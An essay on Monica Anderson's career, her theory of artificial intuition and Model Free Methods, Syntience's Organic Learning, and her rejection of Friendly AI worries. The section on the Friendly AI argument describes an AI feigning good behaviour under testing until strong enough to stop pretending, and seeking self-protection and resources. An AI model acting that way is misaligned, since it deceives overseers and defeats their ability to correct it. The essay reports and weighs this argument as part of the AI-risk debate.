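# Monica Anderson on artificial intuition and Friendly AI

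## Monica Anderson's career and the two debates behind the work

Monica Anderson is a software engineer and independent AI researcher in Silicon Valley who founded the research company Syntience. Anderson argues for artificial intuition, meaning AI that judges from accumulated experience rather than logical inference, and dismisses the fear that advanced AI could escape human control. Both positions come from the same view of intelligence. They attract interest partly because Anderson spent years building the rule-based systems that dominated commercial AI in the 1980s and 1990s, then gave up on them as a route to general intelligence about a decade before neural networks took over the field.

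### Career and writings

Anderson earned a master's degree in computer science at Linköping University in Sweden, with a minor in electrical engineering. Anderson's *Monica Anderson Biography*, a page from about 2024, describes the career that followed as "industrial strength 20th Century AI", mostly language processing and programming in Lisp. The page leaves out most employers, but Anderson's *Monica Anderson*, a profile on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, lists three expert systems that checked product configurations for the network-equipment maker Cisco, followed by language processing for Kanisa, Google, Kosmix and Sensai. The Cisco work ended in 1994. Anderson's work at Google, which ended in 2006, included improving the quality of web search.

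Anderson gives 1 January 2001 as the date of the move from applying AI to researching it. Income and stock options from Google helped pay for the research, which Anderson did alongside paid work. Anderson calls the research "entirely self funded", although the same biography mentions the recent loss of a patron of more than five years.

Syntience came next, as a company to hold and finance the research. The IT History Society says it was formed on 13 April 2004, and Syntience's website gives the same year. The company's main result is Organic Learning, a method for learning a language from plain text with a network of discrete units.

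In 2013 Anderson also co-founded Sensai, a text-analysis company, and became its chief technology officer. SiliconANGLE's *Sensai launches new platform that lets companies leverage their unstructured data* (2015) reported that Sensai's early clients included Siemens, UBS and the hedge fund WorldQuant. Anderson designed the company's data language, CDL, pronounced "cuddle". BigDATAwire's *Text Analytics Firm Gets Seed Money to Build ‘Cuddle’* (2015) described CDL as a set of about 40 operators for cleaning, clustering and displaying text, and reported that the company had seven employees and $900,000 in seed funding. Siemens used Sensai's software on a library of more than 1.4 million documents. Outside sources document Sensai better than any other part of Anderson's career, but readers can learn little from it about artificial intuition. An analyst had to program CDL by hand, and the company's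 chief executive, Jonas Lamis, spoke of deep learning as something to add in 2016 or 2017.

The ideas themselves appear in a string of blogs, essays and talks:

- The website *Artificial Intuition* dates from 2007.
- Two essays in *h+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication, followed: "Problem Solved: Unfriendly AI" in December 2010 and "Reduction Considered Harmful" in March 2011.
- *Experimental Epistemology* is a blog in numbered chapters. The listing for Ghost's *Experimental Epistemology* dates the first three to June 2017. Chapters 8 and 9 describe Organic Learning and the server that runs it.
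- The current newsletter is Anderson's *Zeroth Principles of AI*. The directory entry for Reletter's *Zeroth Principles of AI* counted 26 issues by mid-2026, the latest of them "Beyond Science", from May 2025.

Anderson also ran a Silicon Valley AI meetup for five years, through more than a hundred meetings.

None of this has gone through academic review. Anderson says, "I have no academic publications", and explains that posting to the main preprint server would require two published authors to vouch for the work. Syntience keeps the learning algorithm as a trade secret. Outsiders can check some of its outputs by downloading test code and sending text to the company's server, but they cannot inspect or rebuild the learning program.

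Outside coverage has mostly described Anderson's work. The blog SciVortex (2012) presented artificial intuition as an alternative to machines that search through every possible solution. On The Futurists podcast, in the episode *Holistic Principles and AI* (2023), Anderson claimed that aligning AI with human wishes is trivial, and Alexander Kruel included Anderson in a series of interviews on AI risk for the forum LessWrong. The IT History Society entry reads as if the company wrote it, and even includes its business plan. There is plenty of first-hand material on what Anderson thinks, which is the best kind of evidence for that, but nearly all the evidence on how well the software works also comes from Anderson. Some labels need care too, such as Anderson's claim to 23 years of research on large language models. That count starts in 2001, when hardly anyone used the term and the project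 had little in common with the systems now called by that name.

### Hand-written rules against learning from data

Anderson's work at Cisco belongs to one side of an old division in AI. On that side, people who understand a problem write down what they know as rules, and a program draws logical conclusions from them. Expert systems are the standard commercial form of this approach. Brown and O'Leary (1995) explain in their university tutorial, *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, that developers make these systems practical by restricting the domain until they can put in enough of the relevant knowledge.

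An invented configuration checker, much smaller than anything Cisco would have used, is enough to see the method at work. Suppose a company sells a router as a metal chassis with four slots, into which customers plug cards. An engineer who knows the product dictates these rules:

1. If the order has more than four cards, reject it.
2. If the cards together draw more than 300 watts, reject it.
3. If the order includes a fibre card and the software is older than version 9, add an upgrade to version 9.
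4. If no rule has rejected the order and no other rule applies, approve it.

A customer orders three cards at 80 watts each, one of them a fibre card, with version 8 of the software. A program called an inference engine compares these facts with the "if" half of each rule. Three cards are fewer than four, and their total of 240 watts is less than 300, so the first two rules don't apply. The third does, and the engine adds the upgrade to the order. It then runs through the rules again with the new fact included, and approves the order when no more rules apply. The engine can also print the rules it used, so the engineer can see exactly why the order went through, an advantage that is still hard to achieve with learned systems.

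A year later the company releases a card that is twice as wide, and a customer orders three. There are still three cards and they still draw 240 watts, so the checker approves an order that needs six slots in a box that has four. The output doesn't distinguish this approval from the last one. A technician holding the new card would notice the problem in a second, without having learned a rule about it.

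This problem is called brittleness. A rule-based system can perform excellently on ordinary cases but fail badly once a situation falls outside its rules. The engineer can repair the checker by counting occupied slots instead of cards, but then someone designs a card that blows hot air onto its neighbour, and the rules don't cover airflow. Each repair covers only the case that prompted it. This is tolerable in a product catalogue, because the manufacturer decides what exists and can update the rules with each launch, but nobody can list in advance everything that a program meant to cope with everyday life will encounter.

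The frame problem is a related but more exact difficulty. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed it in 1969, while trying to express in formal logic how a machine could reason about its own actions. Their scheme describes the world as a series of situations, and an action turns one situation into the next. It is easy enough to state what an action changes, but it does not follow logically that everything else stays the same. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. To prove that the call could take place, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking in the telephone book.

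For each fact *f* that an action *a* leaves alone, the programmer needs a statement of this kind:

if *f* holds in situation *s*, then *f* holds in the situation that results from doing *a* in *s*.

McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that *n* actions and *m* changeable facts might require *m* × *n* such statements. A modest machine with 50 actions and 200 facts could need 10,000, nearly all too obvious for a person to think of.

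Logicians did find ways to reduce the number of statements needed. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that one can often write a single statement per fact, listing every action that could change it, and assume that nothing else does. This solves much of the frame problem as McCarthy and Hayes posed it, but it depends on the list being complete, and the configuration checker failed because its list was incomplete. Anderson uses "frame problem" for the wider difficulty of knowing in advance what will matter, which Reiter's method does not solve.

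The other side of the division has programs learn from examples. A learned configuration checker might start with 10,000 past orders, each marked as installed or sent back. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its predictions match the record, and nobody writes a rule about slots. This checker might well approve the first order of double-width cards too, since nothing like them appears in its history. But once a few of those orders come back, further training can correct the program, even if no engineer has worked out what went wrong. The drawbacks are that nobody can look up the reason for a decision in a list of rules, and that the program's accuracy is limited by its examples.

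When Anderson changed sides in 2001, learning methods were already useful in search and speech recognition, but few people expected them to produce general intelligence. Today's leading AI systems all learn from data. It is harder to judge whether this supports Anderson's particular theory than whether it counts against hand-written rules.

### The argument for Friendly AI

The second debate concerns what happens if general intelligence arrives. Its main advocates around 2010 were the Singularity Institute, a non-profit research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the community around LessWrong, which institute researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had supplied the term "Friendly AI" for systems that act to benefit humans and avoid harming them, once advanced enough to make real-world plans in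 pursuit of goals. The definition also covers machines far beyond that point, so a design that is safe only while the AI has limited intelligence does not qualify.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) is the fullest short statement from the period. The following argument comes from that paper and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, written about a year later.

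1. **Designing AI is itself intellectual work.** A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work would therefore be better at designing machines, and its successors better still. The statistician I. J. Good drew this conclusion in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion".
2. **The process could be fast.** Improvements might get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Against that, by the time someone writes the crucial software there may be plenty of spare hardware on which to run many fast copies. Humans are also unlikely to sit near the upper limit of intelligence, being merely the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation.
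3. **Great intelligence brings great power.** A machine of this kind could break into computer networks, do its own science, manipulate people, and act faster than anyone could respond.
4. **Intelligence does not bring human values with it.** Human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and nothing guarantees that a mind from elsewhere in that range would care about people.
5. **Almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek the same means.** It will do better at nearly anything if it protects itself, keeps its goals intact and acquires resources. Human life depends on some of those resources. The danger is thus indifference and not hatred, and the 2010 paper expressly sets aside the "robot rebellion" of science fiction.
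6. **Testing and confinement are unreliable.** An AI with the wrong goals could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Rules added on top of its goals would pit human ingenuity against a superior intelligence, and even if one laboratory kept its machine locked up, others would soon build their own.
7. **So the goals have to be right beforehand.** They must also stay right while the machine rewrites itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi does not want people to die, so he refuses the pill. An AI that truly preferred to be Friendly should refuse to edit that preference away for the same reason.

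The steps are conditional, and their proponents presented them that way. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, and that they could not be very confident that one would arrive within a few decades. They thought the stakes justified early work anyway. The forecasts MIRI surveyed varied widely. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion by 2060, while the physicist Michael Nielsen put the probability of one by 2100 between 0.2% and about 70%. At a 2006 conference on the future of AI, 41% of participants said machines would never reach the human level.

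Critics tended to attack the second step. In a 2016 Econlib reply to Yudkowsky's numbered version of the argument, the economist Bryan Caplan thought that Robin Hanson, another economist, had won a debate with Yudkowsky over sudden take-off. Caplan also complained that a bare "possibility" of runaway improvement exists in any scenario, and he wanted a probability with a date. That is a fair demand, though a low probability would not settle the matter for someone who thinks human survival is at stake.

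Anderson's objection comes instead from the first debate. MIRI lists "literalness" among the features of any superintelligence, meaning that it would act only on precise specifications of rules and values. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees about an AI's motivations, reasoning that computer code runs almost perfectly predictably. Such a machine somewhat resembles the configuration checker, in that its purpose is written out exactly and it follows that purpose even when the result is disastrous. Anderson's biography accordingly describes "Paperclip Maximizers", imaginary AIs that turn the world into paperclips because someone told them to make paperclips, as "old AI and now totally irrelevant".

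The resemblance is only partial. The same 2010 paper suggests that an AI might learn human values by observing people and asking them questions, which is not a rule-based approach. The first two steps of the argument also depend on what a machine can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. To argue that Friendly AI is "irrelevant" because it is "old AI", Anderson also needs to claim that a machine that learns to understand the world would be limited, or well behaved, in ways that a machine following rules would not.

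## The case for intuition before reasoning and against reduction

Before an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, someone has to decide that weight and wind matter and the colour of the paint does not. Anderson's central claim is that AI researchers spent decades automating the calculation and left people to make the decision, which was the part that required intelligence. A machine would have to learn to make such decisions from experience, using something closer to intuition than to logic.

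### Anderson's vocabulary

Anderson capitalises some ordinary words and gives them narrow meanings. A Model is a simplified description of part of the world, such as an equation, a rule set or a program, that people use to compute answers. The rules in the configuration checker are a Model of routers. Reduction is turning a messy real situation into a Model by deciding what matters and discarding the rest. Understanding is the learned ability to tell what matters. Anderson thinks it must come before reasoning, and writes in the newsletter post "Experimental Epistemology", "You cannot Reason about that which you do not Understand". Model Free Methods solve problems without a Model supplied in advance. They include learning from examples, trial and error, and recognising patterns.

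Anderson uses "reduction" to mean simplifying, while philosophers usually use it for the claim that everything consists of simpler parts. Stephen Downes, who writes about knowledge and learning, noticed two senses of the word mixed together in an article on complexity. In one, all knowledge follows logically from statements of a certain type. The article's remark that "knowledge always reduces reality" is much closer to Anderson's meaning. Someone can believe that an aeroplane wing is only its particles and still agree with Anderson that choosing what to leave out is the hard part of describing it.

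The word "model" is more confusing. Engineers who train neural networks call the finished network a model, so in their vocabulary a Model Free language model is a contradiction. "Model-free" also has a technical sense in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. A model-free program learns which actions earn rewards without learning to predict what its surroundings will do next. A "model-based" program does learn to make those predictions, but if it learns them entirely from experience, it could still count as Model Free in Anderson's sense, because no programmer gave it a Model.

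Anderson argues that most everyday thinking doesn't use logic. Logic and other Models work only after someone has reduced the situation to fit them, and that work never ends because the world changes and nobody knows all of it. She concludes that a machine that does its own reduction must be built on methods that don't need a Model.

### Everyday thinking without logic

"Most humans have not been taught logical thinking, but most humans are still intelligent," Anderson writes on the opening page of the Artificial Intuition website, which a blogger reposted as *Artificial Intuition* (2012). She says people walk, talk and make sense of the world by intuition, and that computers could do the same but would need a lot of memory. She expected the approach to work wherever a program has to find meaning in low-level data such as text or DNA sequences, and gave speech recognition, machine translation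 and judging the quality of web pages as examples.

A lack of lessons in logic is weak evidence that people don't use it. Children follow the grammar of their language years before anyone explains it to them, so people could be using logic without lessons too. How people perform a task is better evidence. Psychologists have found that a fielder can catch a ball by watching it once it is high and adjusting their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. This supports Anderson, since the fielder doesn't need to estimate the ball's speed and angle and calculate where it will land.

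Other movements fit Anderson's case less well. In 1995 Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan had people move a hand in the dark and then report where it was. The pattern of errors suggested that the brain was combining sensation with a prediction, based on its own commands, of where the hand should be. The researchers called this an internal model. Nobody supplied it from outside, and the person is unaware of using it, but it is still a simplified description that produces answers, so thinking that feels like intuition can rely on a model.

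SciVortex matched Anderson's intuition to an "implicit system" in the brain. An essay on Cambridge University Press's blog criticizes that kind of division, especially theories that contrast a fast, error-prone, intuitive system with a slow, rational one. It mainly objects that they treat intuition as inferior, an objection Anderson would share. But the objection to splitting the mind in two also applies to a theory that puts intuition first. The premise holds in the modest sense that people do a great deal without conscious, step-by-step logic, but this doesn't establish what the brain does instead.

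### Mathematica and the work done beforehand

An interviewer asked Anderson when machines would be as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Anderson took this as a question about Reduction and answered that Mathematica, a commercial program for solving mathematical problems, can finish the job if a person has chosen the formulas and knows the value of every input. "But here the Reduction was done by a human so Mathematica is not AI," Anderson said.

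Suppose someone wants to know when a cup of tea will be cool enough to drink. One Model says that the tea loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room:

T(t) = 20 + 70e^(−0.05t)

Here the room is at 20 °C, the tea starts at 90 °C, *t* is the time in minutes, and 0.05 is a measured cooling rate. For T = 60, Mathematica returns about 11 minutes. A person, not the program, decided to track temperature and to assume that the room would stay at 20 °C and nobody would add milk. Anderson makes the same point about programming, which she says is 1% about Understanding programming and 99% about Understanding the reality that the specification describes.

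David Chapman, who writes the website Meaningness, reached a similar view independently. He argues that all formal methods need a formal specification of the problem, and he collected rules of thumb for getting from a vague domain to the point where such methods apply. He complains that the Bayesian approach, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, ignores this stage entirely.

This is the strongest premise in the argument, and counterexamples are hard to think of. The verdict on Mathematica depends more on definition. Anderson's website defines AI as the set of problems whose solution would require intelligence, and an integral that takes a good student an hour seems to be one of them. Anderson can answer that the intelligence went into setting up the integral, but that would define intelligence as Reduction without showing that it is.

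### One ambiguous word, translated twice

Machine translation, one of the tasks on Anderson's list, illustrates the contrast. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that computers would never translate reliably without human help. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Someone translating this into French has to choose between *stylo*, a writing pen, and *parc*, a playpen.

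A programmer working with rules might start with a dictionary that lists both words and defaults to *stylo*, the more common one. That gives the wrong answer, so the programmer adds a table of sizes and a rule that a thing must be smaller than whatever it is in. A toy box is 60 cm wide and can't fit in a writing pen, so the program switches to *parc*. Then the program gets a sentence from a spy novel, "The camera was in the pen." The table lists cameras as 12 cm wide, so the program chooses *parc* again, which means a playpen. The programmer can add miniature cameras to the table, but each time, a person had to understand the sentence to see whether size mattered.

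Now take a program that learns from examples. Suppose it has 960 English sentences containing "pen", each with a French translation made by a person. In 900 of them the translator chose *stylo*, and in 60 *parc*. The program counts which words appear nearby:

| Clue | Near *stylo* | Near *parc* | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 900 | 60 | 15 to 1 for *stylo* |
| "toy" | 9 (1%) | 18 (30%) | 30 times better for *parc* |
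| "box" | 45 (5%) | 6 (10%) | 2 times better for *parc* |

The odds against *parc* start at 15 to 1. The word "toy" shifts them to 2 to 1 in its favour, and "box" raises that to 4 to 1. The program contains no rules about size or facts about playpens. It will probably handle the spy novel too, if its examples include spy stories. When it makes a mistake, someone adds the corrected sentence and the counts change.

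### What a system without Models gives up

The learned translator's choices are never certain to be right. At odds of 4 to 1, a fifth of such choices should be wrong, while the tea equation gives the correct time whenever its assumptions hold. Anderson accepts this limitation openly, calling all intelligences "best-effort" systems that must sometimes fail and learn from it. Anderson also did not originally present intuition as superior in every respect. *Logic vs. Intuition* (Bryanton, 2009) reproduces a passage from the website in which Anderson writes that logic is "not better, just different", that each has advantages, and that some problems need both.

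Giving up hand-written Models also makes a system harder to explain. The configuration checker could print the rules it used, and the little translator could print its table. A network with billions of adjustable numbers has no equally readable record, although people disagree about how much this matters. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists' understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting what a network has learned to the thing in the world they want to explain, not by the network's complexity or opacity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. If so, explanation without hand-written Models is much more laborious but still possible. Proof of correctness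 is harder to recover, because explaining how the translator chose *parc* doesn't show that *parc* was the right word.

### Models that need endless updating

Anderson says that the problem with Reduction is the Frame problem of McCarthy and Hayes seen from a different angle, and that AI researchers have ignored it for decades. Because the world keeps changing, a program must continually update even a well-chosen Model of it. Anderson proposes to avoid these updates by not using Models.

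Anderson's version stretches McCarthy and Hayes's original problem a good deal. Their problem can arise even in a tiny, fully known world, while hers concerns a large world that nobody knows completely. Both involve deciding what a reasoner can safely ignore, but solving one doesn't necessarily solve the other.

Learning doesn't remove the need for updates either. If the translator's examples all date from before tablet computers, it will take "tablet" to mean a pill or a slab of stone until someone notices and supplies new sentences. That person needn't work out which rule was at fault or write a better one, so maintenance takes less work. In a field as large as language, that difference may decide what is practical.

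Anderson also thinks Models fail badly when combined, and compares long chains of them to Rube Goldberg machines, the absurdly elaborate contraptions of American cartoons. Arithmetic supports this. If ten Models are each right 90% of the time, each depends on the one before, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). However, the same calculation applies to a chain of ten learned predictions.

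More recently, Anderson has put the point in terms of complex and complicated problems, including in the 2023 episode of The Futurists, where Anderson also sorted all problem-solving methods into Models and Model Free Methods. A jet engine is usually considered complicated because it has thousands of parts, but an engineer can describe how they affect one another and expect the description to stay true. An economy is usually considered complex because its members react to one another and even to forecasts about the economy. An article in The Point describes complex adaptive systems as having many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody could predict from any one of them, and gives ecosystems and the human body as other examples. In Anderson's scheme, Models suit the engine and Model Free Methods suit the economy. Anderson's May 2025 newsletter post "Beyond Science" is subtitled "Holism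 Will Dominate The 21st Century".

The distinction is useful as a warning, but it divides methods too sharply. The atmosphere is a standard example of a complex system, and forecasters have made useful predictions about it for decades by solving equations from physics. Anderson is right that these Models need upkeep, since forecasters must constantly add new measurements and their predictions lose accuracy after a week or two, but the Models are useful enough to justify the work.

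### Building a machine that reduces for itself

Anderson concludes that AIs "must use nothing but Model Free Methods", because only these can run without a prior Reduction and so perform one automatically. The argument rests on a regress. If a machine uses a Model to decide what matters in a situation, something had to pick that Model by deciding what matters when picking Models. If another Model made that choice, something had to pick that Model too. The regress can stop at a method that works without a Model.

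The regress can also stop at a Model that the machine never had to choose. Evolution equips a newly hatched chick to peck at things that look like grain, and the chick improves from there. A designer could likewise give a machine a rough starting Model and let experience correct it. Anderson includes instincts among the basic concepts of machine learning, so she may not object to this, but it is incompatible with "nothing but". The regress supports the weaker conclusion that a machine can't get all its judgements of relevance from Models that people wrote for it. Logic could still run on top of what the machine has learned, much as a child who already understands the world learns algebra.

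Some writers agree with Anderson that relevance is important but conclude that machines will never be able to judge it. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, the philosopher Johannes Jaeger treats the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, start from complexity, as Anderson does. They argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible because human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that runs on a computer.

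Anderson can grant the first two steps of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. A program can learn to speak without a mathematical description of the brain, just as a child does. Their conclusion follows only if copying the brain is the only way to reproduce its abilities, and that needs a separate argument. In an endorsement of their book, the philosopher Ernie Lepore argues more bluntly that AI applies patterns from old dialogues to new ones, but every dialogue is different, and so "The old patterns never work." This is false as stated, because chatbots that learned from old text now routinely answer new questions.

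### Whether a trained network is itself a Model

A trained network keeps some regularities from its data, discards most of the detail, and computes answers from what is left. This matches Anderson's definition of a Model almost word for word. Sullivan treats deep neural networks as models, and so did the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes a particular account of how nature produced the data and estimates its details, while the other treats nature's mechanism as unknown and looks for whatever predicts well. Breiman called the second approach, which is close to what Anderson recommends, "algorithmic modeling".

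Anderson's wording shifts on this point. In the interview, Anderson says the way past the Frame problem is "not using Models". In the Sensai years, Anderson insisted instead that the system itself should create all Models of the problem domain through learning, rather than rely on limited ones from programmers. If the first claim is about machines like the translator, the translator's table of counts refutes it, because the table is a Model of French usage. The table is consistent with the second claim, which is also the more sensible reading of the definition of Model Free Methods, since that definition excludes only Models supplied in advance.

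On the second reading, a "Model Free" system still has a Model, and the term describes where that Model came from. The faults Anderson finds in Models, such as going stale or failing outside familiar conditions, must then be faults of hand-written Models in particular. Some of them are worse in hand-written Models, but the learned configuration checker could also wrongly approve the first double-width cards. Its advantage was that it could then improve from the returned orders.

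### What the designer still supplies

Nobody told the translator that "toy" was a clue, but someone decided that it should count words, ignore their order, and treat "toy" and "box" as independent evidence. The assumption of independence is plainly wrong for a story about a toy box, where the two words come as a pair and the program counts nearly the same clue twice. Anderson uses the term Reduction for such decisions about what matters and what to discard.

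A learner needs some such assumptions. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell showed in 1980 that a program with no preference among possible rules does no better on new cases than one that only looks up old ones. Suppose the translator looks for three clue words, each either present or absent. That makes eight combinations, and 256 possible rules for assigning *stylo* or *parc* to them. After it has seen seven of the eight, two rules still fit, and they give different answers for the eighth. The examples alone can't settle which rule to use, so the design has to include some basis for choosing, such as a preference for simpler rules.

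The choice of data also brings in human assumptions. Parliamentary debates contain few mentions of playpens, so a translation program trained on them will have little data on the word. Google DeepMind's weather forecaster GraphCast, released in 2023, learned from past weather and outdid the leading physics-based system on most measures. But the record it learned from was a reconstruction, in which a physics-based program had filled the gaps between measurements, so its success is not a clear case of learning without Models. In 2008 the magazine editor Chris Anderson popularized the idea of "theory-free" science, that enough data would make theories unnecessary. Philosophers of science object that people use theories to choose what to measure, how to record it and what counts as success.

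Monica Anderson has a partial answer, which is that the system must create all Models *of the problem domain*, but the designer is free to supply a theory of learning. "Experimental Epistemology" offers several maxims as "implementation hint[s]" for this purpose, including Patrick Winston's "You can only learn that which you already almost know" and the principle that useful novelty comes from variation and selection. Anderson places these maxims in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and holds that science has no equations for concepts such as learning because science itself depends on them. This is why the motto of Anderson's newsletter is "Machine Learning is not Scientific."

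That motto claims too much. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the prediction error of language models falls along a smooth mathematical curve as the models get larger. The curve can be written as an equation about learning, even if it doesn't explain how learning works. But the distinction between a theory of learning and a theory of the subject has some merit. Engineers have used much the same network design for text, images and proteins, which they could not have done with the rules for router cards.

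It is hard to say where one kind of theory ends and the other begins. Another maxim in the same post is "You are known by the company you keep", which Anderson uses to justify embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent words. The maxim adapts a 1957 remark by the linguist J. R. Firth that a word's neighbours reveal its meaning. Firth's remark is a claim about language, so a designer who builds it into a language learner has already given the machine some information about what matters.

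## Organic Learning, and whether deep learning proved Anderson right

Organic Learning is Anderson's attempt to build the machine the theory calls for, which starts with no knowledge of a language, reads plain text and works out for itself what matters. Anderson also treats the success of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting numerical weights to reduce error, as proof of the theory. That claim is in tension with Organic Learning, which Anderson designed to do without most of what makes deep learning work.

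### How Organic Learning reads a text

Syntience describes a network of small software objects, written in the programming language Java, that stand in for neurons. The process has four steps:

1. The program reads plain text one character at a time. It begins with an empty network, so it has no dictionary or grammar to consult.
2. It adds units as it needs them, and links between them that play the part of synapses.
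3. Selection favours the useful links. Anderson calls this "Neural Darwinism", after the biologist Gerald Edelman's theory that the brain grows more connections than it needs and keeps those that experience shows to be useful.
4. When learning is over, a separate program called Understanding Machine One (UM1) passes new text through the network. It returns the identification numbers of the units that the text reached.

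In a hypothetical example, the program reads "the cat sat" and later "the cat ran". It might create a unit for "cat" and another for the accidental string "t sa". The "cat" unit would be useful again in the next sentence, while "t sa" would hardly ever be. Anderson's biography and the company's website don't explain what prompts the program to add a unit or how it measures usefulness, and refer readers to chapters 8 and 9 of *Experimental Epistemology* for the algorithm.

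UM1 turns each text into a set of unit numbers, and Anderson compares meanings by Jaccard distance, a standard measure of how little two sets overlap:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The top of the fraction is the number of elements in both sets, and the bottom is the number in at least one. If one sentence reaches units {a, b, c, d} and another reaches {c, d, e}, they share two units out of five, so the distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. A simple spam filter could store the sets for a few hundred messages that people had already sorted, then give each new message the label of its nearest neighbour.

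### The contrast with large language models

Anderson's biography lists the differences from large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The main ones are these:

| | Large language model | Organic Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed list) | Single characters |
| What it learns | Embeddings and other adjustable numbers | Discrete units and links |
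| Comparing meanings | Euclidean distance between lists of numbers | Jaccard distance between sets |
| Learning method | Gradient descent and backpropagation | Neural Darwinism |
| Hardware | Graphics processors | Ordinary processor |
| Training time | Months in the cloud | Five minutes, for syntax |

The learning method is the deepest difference. Suppose a network has a single weight, which it multiplies by its input. If the weight is 3, the input is 2 and the right answer is 10, the network outputs 6 and its squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error, here −16. The negative slope means a larger weight would reduce the error. The training program subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say 5%, from the weight, which becomes 3.8. The network now outputs 7.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Gradient descent repeats this adjustment, and backpropagation efficiently finds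 the slopes for all the weights in a many-layered network.

A link in Organic Learning either exists or doesn't, so it has no slope, and the method needs another way to determine what is useful. Organic Learning also gains little from graphics processors, which are fast because they do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. It follows links from unit to unit, so it spends its time looking things up in scattered parts of memory.

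Anderson counts this as an advantage because main memory is cheaper. One of Anderson's computers has 1.5 terabytes of main memory, while a high-end graphics processor has 80 gigabytes. Anderson thinks the computer could learn much more language than such a processor can hold. That is probably true of one processor, but companies spread large models over many of them, and 19 would have as much memory as Anderson's computer.

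### What the five-minute claim rests on

Syntience claims that Organic Learning can learn "a useful amount of any language on the planet" in five minutes, from 5 MB of text, on an old laptop. The claim applies "under certain constraints", which the website doesn't list. In English, 5 MB is roughly 900,000 words, or about nine novels.

The claim is based on a classification test that Anderson wrote. The system learned enough English in under five minutes on a Mac laptop to get every answer right. Anderson calls the test "simple but fair" and says its sentences were not taken from the training text or designed to trick the system. Anderson published the test data, and a video shows the system being tested repeatedly on the laptop as it learns.

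A perfect score on an easy test can't show how good a system is, because a much better or somewhat worse one might get the same result. The score also tells us less if the test had few questions, since a system that makes no mistakes on 100 questions could still have a true error rate of about 3%. If Anderson used the same test to choose between versions of the design, which the biography doesn't rule out, the score may partly reflect a good fit to those particular questions.

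Outsiders can try only UM1. Anderson says it processes almost a million characters a second on any reasonable machine, and half that on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. This is fast enough for filtering messages. But UM1 only runs a network that has already learned, so outsiders can't use it to find out how long the learning took or whether the same program would do as well in Finnish or Thai.

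There appears to be no independent comparison of Organic Learning with any other language learner, and Anderson's own comparisons vary widely. Intel DevMesh's *Organic Learning*, an undated project page, says that it learns languages "about as well as Deep Learning" and 100 to 1,000 times faster, but gives no measurements. The biography puts the time and energy at about a millionth of what it takes to train a GPT model, and acknowledges that this isn't a fair comparison. It is unfair mainly because large language models learn from far more text. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* puts their training data at trillions of words, which is over a million times as much as Organic Learning reads. A program that was no more efficient per word would save as much time and energy if it read only nine novels, as Organic Learning does.

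A fairer comparison would be with a small network trained on the same 5 MB. Such networks don't need a data centre. In preparing *Watch an A.I. Learn to Write by Reading Nothing but ‘Jane Austen’*, Bhatia (2023) trained tiny language models on a personal computer. For classification, the task Anderson tested, the obvious comparison is fastText, which Armand Joulin and colleagues at Facebook published in 2016. It learns by gradient descent, and they trained it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes without a graphics processor. That is hundreds of times as many words per minute as Anderson reports, though people had labelled fastText's training examples and Organic Learning uses plain text. So Anderson may well have built a fast text classifier, but speed on a laptop doesn't by itself show that Organic Learning is better than gradient descent.

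### Syntax without meaning

Anderson also acknowledges that the public demonstration is limited to syntax. Here, syntax means patterns in how text is put together, not only grammar. The system can learn these patterns without knowing that two different words mean the same thing.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit stands for one word. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" share four words out of five, so their Jaccard distance is 0.2. "The film was bad" and "The film was not good" share three out of six, so their distance is 0.5. The pair with opposite meanings is therefore closer than the pair with similar meanings. A network with units for longer phrases might do better, but it would need to have learned something about what "bad" and "not good" mean to treat them as near-synonyms.

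Anderson's Connectome Algorithms are supposed to discover abstractions, synonyms and related ideas. Around 2024, Anderson said they were "not quite working yet". Anderson was also adapting the system to predict tokens as GPT models do, but had no results to publish. By then, the public had been talking with chatbots for over a year.

Anderson argues that syntax is enough to filter spam, hate speech and advertising, and that this is much cheaper than using a large model. This is plausible, since spam is often recognisable by its wording. But the name "Understanding Machine" overstates the result, because a program that can't recognise synonyms has only a small part of what Anderson means by Understanding. The Intel DevMesh page made a much broader prediction, that Organic Learning would replace deep learning in all language understanding and generation.

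### The claim that deep learning proved the theory

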